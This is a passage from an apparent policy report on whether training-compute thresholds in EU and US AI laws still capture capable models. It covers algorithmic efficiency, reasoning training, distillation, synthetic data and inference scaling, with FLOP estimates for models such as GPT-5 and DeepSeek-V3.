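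If that is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is the benefit of two old ones, which grew as developers built bigger models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a total gain of 6,930 times for the same research, about twice as high, and concludes that the gains that don't depend on scale came to only 2.6 times over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

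Thresholds would be more effective if some gains from better algorithms depend on increasing training compute. A developer that stays just below 10^26 FLOP would miss those gains, so its models should improve more slowly than usually estimated. A small group with a thousandth of that compute would gain even less from the best modern methods.

The evidence that these gains depend on scale is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and they extrapolated the result to about a million times more compute. They also did not test better data or post-training. The Epoch AI newsletter points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is difficult to explain if the gains depend on scale. It suggests that the likelier cause is better data, which a developer can use without crossing a threshold.

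### Why reasoning training buys more per operation

Reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning applied after pre-training, can also improve a model with little additional compute. The developer gives the model problems with answers that a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out its working, the program marks the answer, and the training strengthens the kind of working that led to correct answers. After thousands of rounds, the model produces longer and better working and gets more answers right.

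At the end of pre-training, more pre-training compute helps very little. By the Chinchilla formula, adding 10% lowers a model's reducible loss by less than 2%. Most of the training text also has nothing to do with solving problems. The model has learned a great deal of mathematics, but it has had no training in carrying a long calculation through to a correct answer. Reasoning training targets that weakness, so each operation improves problem-solving more than it would in further pre-training.

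Early reasoning training raised benchmark scores sharply. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a 2024 reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The researchers think the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has not published that figure or confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, after reasoning training that used an estimated fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

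An estimate listed in the Epoch AI newsletter puts the benefit of the first reasoning models at roughly a tenfold saving in compute on GPQA and MATH. Part of this saving came from the models thinking longer when they answered, which training compute doesn't measure. Both benchmarks also consist of questions with definite answers, which suit reasoning training best.

All four laws count reinforcement learning, or appear to, so a developer can't use it to hide compute. But it can help a developer train a more capable model with the compute the law allows. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on reasoning training uses 9.5 × 10^25 in total, which is under the American threshold. If the early tenfold gain held at this scale, the model would do as well on mathematics as one with 8 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and no reasoning training.

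The gain has probably not stayed so large. In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it started at a tenth of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal, and after that it could grow only as fast as developers' total budgets. The gains that took the least compute probably came first. But few developers publish how much compute they use after pre-training, and the Epoch AI newsletter lists the rate of progress in post-training among the field's open problems. Outsiders therefore can't say how much an extra operation of reasoning training improves a model in 2026 compared with two years ago.

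### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3

Strong models have ended up below both thresholds without any sign that their developers were trying to avoid the law. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is two thirds of the American threshold and less than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. OpenAI has given no figure, and if the true one is 50% higher than the estimate, GPT-5 was at the American threshold.

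According to the Epoch AI newsletter, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, using around a fifth as much training compute. OpenAI can hardly have been avoiding a 10^26 threshold, because none was in force when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The federal threshold had ended, and California had not yet enacted SB 53. GPT-5 was also far above the EU's threshold.

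DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case under the EU's threshold, because DeepSeek published the numbers needed to calculate its compute. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's line. The reasoning training that turned it into R1-Zero would have brought the total to about 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, about seven months before the EU's duties began. It had a more pressing reason to save compute, because American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. By September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with estimated compute still under 4 × 10^24 FLOP, had reached a score on the Artificial Analysis index that Grok 4 had been the first model in Scher's data to reach, less than three months earlier.

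Differences of this size are common, even within one company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. After allowing for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. The European and American thresholds differ only tenfold. Specialised training and tuning for the test may explain part of the difference in efficiency, but a regulator who knows only a model's compute will often misjudge how it compares with other models.

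### Whether it matters that this is "natural progress"

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are surely examples of what Heim and Koessler call "natural progress", meaning better methods. It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI or DeepSeek of evasion, and there would be nothing for a fine to punish or an anti-avoidance rule to prohibit.

A dangerous model below the compute threshold is no easier for a regulator to find when its developer wasn't trying to evade the law. Better algorithms and post-training may even weaken a threshold more than deliberate avoidance does, because all developers adopt them, including those that don't know about the law.

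Regulators may have time to adjust, as Heim and Koessler expect, if they move fast enough. Experts and governments were already pressing for a new EU threshold in July 2025, and in April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to one. Over those eight months or so, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have halved if efficiency improved threefold a year, and fallen to less than a third if it improved sixfold. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the compute needed sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another architecture that good could cut the compute needed for a capability from the American threshold to near the European one before any review had begun.

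### Whether the frontier stays above the line

Defenders of thresholds can reply that leading developers usually use their efficiency gains to build stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, the strongest models will stay above any fixed threshold, and the models below it will trail them.

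Mertens and colleagues provide the best statistical evidence that better algorithms lift models below the threshold. They attribute 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to compute. Methods shared across the industry improved by a factor of 7.5 over the period their data covers, or roughly 3.5 times a year, while the compute of the top-scoring models rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell by a factor of 50.

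The 5,000-fold increase in compute looks too high. It compares GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and so implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, some twenty times more than other outside estimates. If the increase was smaller, compute would still be the largest factor, but by a smaller margin over better methods. The data also stop in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out.

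The number of models above the EU threshold fits the reply. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the months after April 2026, so the threshold should continue to cover new models. The American threshold is less certain to cover leading models. It is ten times higher, and if the estimate for GPT-5 is right, a leading company's flagship model fell below it. OpenAI would probably still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but a company that had never trained a model above the threshold would not.

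Counts of the models a law covers can't settle the question because they don't measure what the uncovered ones can do. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained on 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The law covers that model, and regulators can see the danger coming. Other developers will be able to reach the same capability with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 18 months if methods become 3 times as efficient each year, 11 months at 6 times, and 7 months at 16 times. A fixed threshold therefore works as an early warning, giving governments some months to prepare before the capability is available to developers that the law doesn't cover.

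### Lowering the threshold or raising it

People who worry about models' absolute capabilities want the threshold to fall. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, is writing about a stricter system than any now in force, in which governments would ban training runs above the threshold and monitor large groups of chips. He thinks that as methods improve, dangerous training will need fewer and fewer chips, and that controlling compute will no longer work once a single consumer graphics card is enough. He would therefore also restrict some research on better methods.

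If a reporting law kept lowering its compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability, it would soon cover far too many developers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Lowering it by a factor of 3 every year would bring it to about 4 × 10^23 after three years. Nearly every serious developer of general-purpose models would then have duties meant for a handful.

The main argument for raising the threshold is that it should pick out the most advanced models of the day. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 would have to rise to about 1.3 × 10^27 three years later to keep pace. That is more than 3,000 times the figure reached by the argument for lowering it. To choose between the two, legislators have to decide whether they want to cover models above a certain level of danger or only the most advanced models, and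 no technical measurement can decide that for them.

Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower the threshold. But if experience shows that the models just above it pose little risk, they think regulators should raise it, especially as falling costs bring in smaller companies that find the duties harder to bear. Society may also get better at defending itself against what a given model can do, which would be another reason to raise it.

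In the EU, the pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the experts in favour of a revision. The European Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 but had still made no commitment by April 2026. Ansari notes that Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but has no formula for automatic updates, so every change needs a new decision.

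Regularly updating the threshold may not be enough. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind say updates could account for better pre-training methods if those were the only change. They worry that developers now gain capability from several kinds of training, and nobody can yet measure the effects in a common unit. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP might be about right for models made mostly by pre-training and much too high for models with heavy reasoning training.

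If the Commission raises the EU's threshold to 10^26, as the study for its Joint Research Centre recommended, it will free many developers behind the frontier from duties that are probably excessive for them. It will also learn about models like DeepSeek's successors later. A better arrangement would keep a short notification at 10^25, with the compute figure and a few test results, and require the full set of duties only at 10^26. The notifications would help the Commission decide when to use its power to designate individual models. This arrangement would probably require new legislation, because the AI Act now ties notification and the heavier duties to the same number.

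## Distillation, synthetic data and reuse of earlier models

Better algorithms lower the compute that every developer needs. A developer can also lower its own total by building on an already trained model. The main way is distillation, in which a strong "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student". The student can perform better than its own training compute would suggest, but much of the apparent saving comes from not counting the teacher's compute.

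### How distillation works

The developer first trains a teacher or gets access to one. It then runs text through the teacher and records, at each position, the probability that the teacher gives every possible next token. Finally, it trains the student to produce similar probabilities.

These probabilities carry more information than plain text. If a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting "Canberra" as the last word. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so its student also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

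Developers usually train the student on the real text and the teacher's probabilities together. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − w) × L_text + w × L_teacher

L_text measures how badly the student predicts the real next token, L_teacher measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and w sets how closely the student follows the teacher. If a developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, it can instead train the student on text the teacher generates, such as worked solutions to problems.

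### Three compute bills

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it, and to train the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add up all three. With the usual approximation for large models, their formula becomes

C = 6 × N_T × D_T + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_S × D_S

N_T and N_S are the parameter counts of the teacher and the student, and D_T and D_S are the numbers of tokens each trains on. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, because it needs no backward pass.

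Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It then trains a student with 200 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25. To produce the probabilities, the teacher has to process the student's 25 trillion tokens:

2 × (2 × 10^12) × (25 × 10^12) = 10^26 FLOP

| What the law counts | Total | Over 10^26? |
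|---|---|---|
| Student training | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Student training and teacher generation | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Student training and teacher training | 3.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All three | 4.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Generating the probabilities takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. In general, generation takes N_T/(3 × N_S) times as much compute as the student's training, so it takes more whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. The company can spread this compute over several students by storing the probabilities and reusing them. It could instead have the teacher write 1 trillion tokens of text, which would take only 4 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total for generation and the student's training to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

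The European Commission (2025) excludes teacher training from the count but includes the generation of private synthetic data. Its guidelines don't mention token probabilities, but its general rule should cover the compute used to produce them. If the example is scaled down tenfold, training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and adding generation brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The American definitions don't mention generation, so in the original example a US developer could report 3 × 10^25 FLOP while a regulator argued for 1.3 × 10^26.

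### How much compute distillation saves

The best-known figures for distillation come from small models. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's language model BERT in 2019, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos use data from MiniLLM, a 2023 study in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They conclude that reusing a model can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten.

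The tenfold figure rests on weak evidence, some of which comes from students much smaller than their teachers. Orca, for example, learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a student that uses a tenth of its teacher's compute saves 90% only if it is as good as the teacher. Otherwise, its compute should be compared with that of an ordinarily trained model that performs equally well, as in the MiniLLM data. DistilBERT's 3% doesn't show how much compute ordinary training would have needed to reach 97% of BERT's capabilities.

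The rest of the evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents. In "kickstarting", experienced agents guide a new one. In a 2018 experiment, the new agent needed about a tenth as many steps as an agent trained from scratch to reach the same performance. In "reincarnation", developers reuse earlier agents when training a new one. This cut the compute needed to match the earlier agent by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates weren't explicitly designed to measure compute savings.

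In the worked example, a 60% saving would make the student as good as an ordinary model trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under the American threshold, while a tenfold saving would make it as good as its teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran the larger and more careful test, using teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When they didn't count the compute used to train the teacher, distillation beat ordinary training up to a point that depended on the student's size, after which ordinary training caught up. When they did count it, the best student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same total compute. So a developer that has no teacher and wants only one model would do better to train it normally.

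Lu and Liu give a rough idea of how much training compute a developer can save by using an existing teacher. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter students on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. With a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, the student's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text from its training source fell by 4.3%. Judging by their ordinary training runs, the same improvement would have taken about 70 billion tokens without a teacher, so the student saved nearly 30% of its own training compute. But including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, distillation took about a quarter more compute than ordinary training would have.

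The same arithmetic applies to the 60% saving, if that figure refers to student training alone. Suppose training the student takes one unit of compute and ordinary training would take 2.5. Running the teacher over every token adds N_T/(3 × N_S) units, so the counted total stays below 2.5 only if the teacher is less than 4.5 times the student's size. The EU's rule on generation therefore removes much of the advantage of distilling from a very large teacher, even though it leaves out teacher training. A developer can recover some of that advantage by generating less data or reusing existing generated data.

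These percentages may not hold for frontier models. Lu and Liu's student models each took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly 1/200,000 of the American threshold. Developers also distil at much larger scales. Epoch AI reports that Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to train the small and medium Llama 4 models. This suggests that Meta found distillation worthwhile, but Meta may have done it to make the models cheaper to run, and the report doesn't show how much training compute it saved.

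### Whether students match their teachers

Pistillo and Villalobos write that a student model "will then have the same capabilities" as its teacher. They also quote an explainer in which Miller and Lohn describe distillation as passing on "a subset" of a large model's knowledge. The newer experiments support Miller and Lohn's description.

Lu and Liu's strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, averaged 46.6% on 15 benchmarks. The student averaged 40.1% without distillation and, based on the reported improvement, about 41.2% with it, so distillation closed about a sixth of the gap with the teacher. A teacher the same size as the student closed more than half of a smaller gap and produced a better student.

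A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. The 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's benchmark scores by 4.3% after training on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% after 300 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found a similar "capacity gap" and attribute it to differences in how much the two models can learn. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to imitate. A developer therefore can't keep improving a student below the threshold just by training stronger teachers above it.

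The gains in these experiments were fairly broad, though. Lu and Liu tested their students on 11 other collections of text, including code, law and medicine, and perplexity fell by up to 8.9%, about twice the best improvement on text like the training data. These experiments used distillation during pre-training, on general text, so a developer that trains a student only on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems has less reason to expect it to improve at law.

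A student model trained on one narrow subject could still matter to a regulator if that subject were dangerous. It could keep most of the teacher's skill in one branch of biology, fall far behind in everything else, and look harmless on a general benchmark. But a company that sells general-purpose models would gain little from training one.

### Synthetic data

With synthetic data, a model writes some or all of the text that another model trains on. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4. Generating it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4, according to Epoch AI, which calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

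Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and a quarter of that on generating synthetic data. Its total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the EU's threshold. At ten times the scale, a developer in California could leave the generation compute out of its count and argue that its model took only 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state's threshold. The 25% is the compute added by generation, and it doesn't show how much more ordinary text phi-4 would have needed to become equally good.

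The EU's exemption for public synthetic data leaves a small loophole. A developer could publish text it has generated and argue that it doesn't have to count the compute used to generate it. The reason for the exemption doesn't apply here, since a provider can recognise text it generated itself. Publishing the text would also let competitors use it, so few developers would want to do this just to avoid a few duties. The Commission could close the loophole by limiting the exemption to data generated by others.

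Some uses of models in preparing data don't clearly fit either category. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to judge and filter human-written text, which can improve the training data without adding synthetic tokens. The compute for filtering should probably count under the Commission's general rule, but the guidelines don't address it.

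### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

In model expansion, a developer combines a small model's trained parameters with new ones to form a larger model, then trains it. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random values. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, based on experiments published between 2022 and 2024.

The highest saving, 76.4%, was on DeiT-B, an image model. The same technique saved 39.2% on BERT-Base and 59.9% on a small GPT model. Another technique saved 44.7% on BERT-Base but only 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. The saving depends on both the model and the technique. These models have at most a few hundred million parameters.

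If a 60% saving held at the frontier, a developer could stay just under 10^26 FLOP and get a model as good as an ordinary one trained with 2.5 × 10^26. In the EU, the developer would also have to count the small model's training, because providers must include the compute behind any weights they build into a new model. But in one experiment that training took only 1% of the total, so counting it would have made little difference. Expansion is therefore more like a better algorithm than like distillation, because it saves compute even when all the training is counted.

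A company could also expand another company's open model, but the company would probably exceed the European Commission's one-third limit and would then have to count the original model's training compute too.

### A teacher that stays inside the company

A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it internal, and sell only a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos call this the "Incognito" model. A developer might do this without intending to evade the threshold, because a very large teacher may be too expensive to offer to customers. Meta released its smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, four months before the EU's duties began, while Behemoth, the larger teacher, was still in training.

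In California and New York, a developer that keeps the teacher model internal is still regulated, because a company counts as a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. If it is also a large developer, it must give the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cooley. New York also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

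A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The student isn't a frontier model if its own compute is below the threshold, and because it has its own weights, it is probably not a modified version of the teacher either. The public may therefore get no report on the student, even though it is the model people use.

The EU's position is harder to determine. The European Commission expects providers to notify it before training ends if they foresee crossing the threshold, so they may have to do so before any release. But the guidelines describe providers as training models "with a view to placing" them on the market, and a company could say that it never intended to sell the teacher. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own models if it uses them only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product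 for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A teacher that helped to produce a commercial student also looks fairly essential to a product.

The European Commission might regard teacher and student as one model. It treats everything that a provider develops "downstream" of a large pre-training run as part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. The legal blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled versions too. The annex suggests otherwise, because its exclusion of teacher training would have little purpose if every student were part of its teacher. The Commission should clarify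 which reading it intends.

### Someone has to train the teacher

Distillation needs a teacher to produce a strong student, so in most cases another model or company crosses the threshold instead. If one company trains both models, the teacher brings that company under the American state laws and probably under EU law. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, the competitor has the legal duties and the student's developer may have none.

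A developer could try to avoid this by distilling from a teacher below the threshold. Lu and Liu found that even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens raised a larger student's benchmark scores by 1.3%. But Busbridge and colleagues' result limits the gain. If a teacher and student of equal size are each trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the total including generation is 2.3 × 10^26, and the student should do no better than an ordinary model trained with that much. By the Chinchilla formula, the extra compute would lower reducible loss by at most 12% to 14%. This estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, and benchmark scores may improve more than loss does, but it gives little reason to expect a tenfold compute saving from a teacher below the threshold.

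A developer can gain much more by distilling from a competitor's model, because it doesn't have to train the teacher itself. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The allegation alone doesn't prove this. If it is true, the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out some of the compute that contributed to the model's quality, but OpenAI had already used that compute to train its own model.

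Distilling from a competitor's model is also less convenient than distilling from one's own. The competitor usually sells the model's text output but not its full probabilities, may hide its reasoning, and can cut off a customer that buys suspiciously large amounts. The version it sells may also refuse dangerous questions, so the student model doesn't learn the answers directly. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions except any refusals trained into them, which anyone can remove with further training.

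A regulator gets a warning before the student model appears only if it has authority over the teacher model's developer. If a company trains the teacher in a country with no threshold and doesn't offer it in Europe or the United States, the teacher can exceed the compute threshold without any of these laws clearly applying.

### Counting the teacher or covering the student

Regulators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly by distilling from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, excluding R1. The example is weaker for compute than for cost, because R1 was itself built on V3's base model, whose training is already in V3's total. If R1's reasoning training took about as much compute as R1-Zero's, counting it would bring V3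 to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well under the EU's threshold.

Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward each student's total would cover far too many models. A tiny student for mobile phones would start at 3 × 10^26 FLOP if its teacher took that much to train. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but a developer could then lower each student's total by producing more students. With ten students, each would start at 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

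When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer usually doesn't know how much compute it took. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates based on context and the market price of compute. This could work reasonably well for the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer that paid $10 million for answers can't have bought much more than 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But the price of the answers is a poor guide to how much compute the seller used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues would also exempt other developers' open models, so an open teacher's compute wouldn't count at all.

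Pistillo and Villalobos propose instead to cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however much compute the student's training used. New York's original RAISE Act similarly included models made by using a frontier model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley notes that the Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. This limit would have protected small firms.

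The words "similar capabilities" would have exempted tiny student models, but someone would have had to measure the similarity, and a developer could have influenced the result by choosing weak test conditions. Such a law also needs to define how much teacher output makes a model a student, because nearly every new model trains on some of the chatbot-written text now common on the internet.

Alternatively, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for models built by reuse, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They counted fewer than 40 organisations above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, so they thought regulators could manage the lower threshold. But the tenfold figure comes from the weak evidence above, and a 60% saving would justify lowering the US threshold only to 4 × 10^25. The lower threshold would also become the normal one if most developers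 distil or use synthetic data.

The American states could count the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU does. This would put the student in the worked example over 10^26 without any rule for dividing up the teacher's training compute. They could also require a frontier developer to list the students it releases and publish test results for the most capable ones. This would add little work, since a company that has trained a covered teacher already has regulatory duties and knows which students it made. Neither change would do much about students of open-weight models, and the developers of those students may have no other dealings with the regulator.

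## Spending compute on answers instead of training

A developer can also train a model below the threshold and have it use more compute to answer each question. This inference compute doesn't count toward the EU threshold, and the American definitions don't mention it. This route needs no teacher model and no extra training, but the developer or its customers must pay for the additional compute with every answer.

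### Ways to spend more on an answer

Each token of an answer takes about two operations per active parameter. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes between sequential and parallel ways of spending more compute on an answer. In the sequential way, the model reasons at greater length and corrects itself before it replies. In the parallel way, it answers the same question many times, and a program, a second model or a majority vote selects one answer. Some methods do both by starting several lines of reasoning and continuing only the promising ones.

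Agents can use a lot of inference compute too. Several copies of a model may work on different parts of a task at once, run code or search the web, and read the results. Every token they read or write adds to the compute used.

None of this changes the model's parameters, so its training compute stays the same however many answers it produces, unless the developer uses those answers for further training.

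A little probability shows why many attempts can help. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. More attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero, and the user also needs a way to recognise the correct answer.

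### The exchange rates and the data behind them

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually lets a developer train with about 100 times less compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

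These figures come from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, who give three rates and match each to a kind of task:

| Increase in inference compute per answer | Cut in training compute | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills |
| 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts |
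| 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, seen only in coding and formal mathematics |

Pistillo and Villalobos present the middle row as the usual rate, but the 2023 report limits it to reasoning tasks. The top row is a better guide for ordinary language tasks.

The data are also old and narrow. Villalobos and Atkinson tested agents that play the board game Hex, varying how far each agent searched before it moved. They also used published results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's model for programming contests, and Minerva, Google's mathematics model. They didn't measure the effect of longer written reasoning, which is now a standard way to spend inference compute, partly because they found little data on it.

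The bottom row has the weakest support. It extrapolates AlphaCode's results over twice the range that the researchers fitted, and they say they have low confidence in it. Minerva's accuracy stopped improving after a certain number of attempts, even when any correct attempt counted as a success. When AlphaCode could submit only ten answers per problem, extra inference could replace at most a factor of ten in training compute, and this took about 28 times as much inference.

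### What newer models show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for the same trade-off in public test results for recent models. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow at MIRI, which wants much stricter compute thresholds. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude in training takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference.

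His token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. A smaller model also uses fewer operations per token. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla formula for balancing model size and data, the larger models would have about three times as many parameters, and the difference in inference compute would be less than fivefold. Extra inference may therefore be more compute-efficient on this test than he reports. But the comparison is rough, because many of the training figures are estimates and each group mixes older and newer models.

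He also compares two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every inference budget. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. These estimates come from only two effort settings per model, but they suggest that no single exchange rate will fit every task.

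The strongest evidence that recent models can use very large token budgets comes from cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only when allowed more than 10 million tokens.

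In a separate study, AISI tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. The choice of model mattered more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. Better methods and more training compute probably both contributed to that difference.

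A developer can also plan for heavy inference before training starts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models with the same inference budget, so smaller models make more attempts at each problem. If the developer knows this budget in advance, it should train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla formula recommends. A developer restricted to just under 10^25 FLOP could get better results this way without more training compute.

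### What the saving costs

Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but trains one with only 10^24. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model has about 9 × 10^10 parameters. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens then takes

2 × (9 × 10^10) × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10^14 FLOP

At the less favourable end of the middle rate in the table, a hundredfold saving in training requires 1,000 times as much inference, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP per answer. The developer saved roughly 10^26 FLOP in training, and it will have spent all of that after

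10^26 / (2 × 10^17) = 5 × 10^8

or 500 million answers. The larger model would have used some compute on those answers too, but only about a hundredth as much.

A chatbot with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would reach this point in less than two days. After that, the developer would be using far more compute than if it had trained the larger model. Even a company keen to avoid an audit would have trouble justifying this, and its users would wait longer for answers.

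Generating a small number of high-effort answers costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train the larger model. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, each answer costs about 14 cents in chip time, and 10,000 cost $1,400. The true cost would be higher, because that price is optimistic and chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but not by enough to change the comparison.

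Heavy inference therefore makes the most sense for a few valuable answers, such as a mathematical proof or a flaw in an important program. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference cheap in their mass-market products and to use more capable, expensive versions internally or for a few customers. They mention AI research as one possible internal use. A regulator that tests only the public product could underestimate what the same model does for the company's own researchers.

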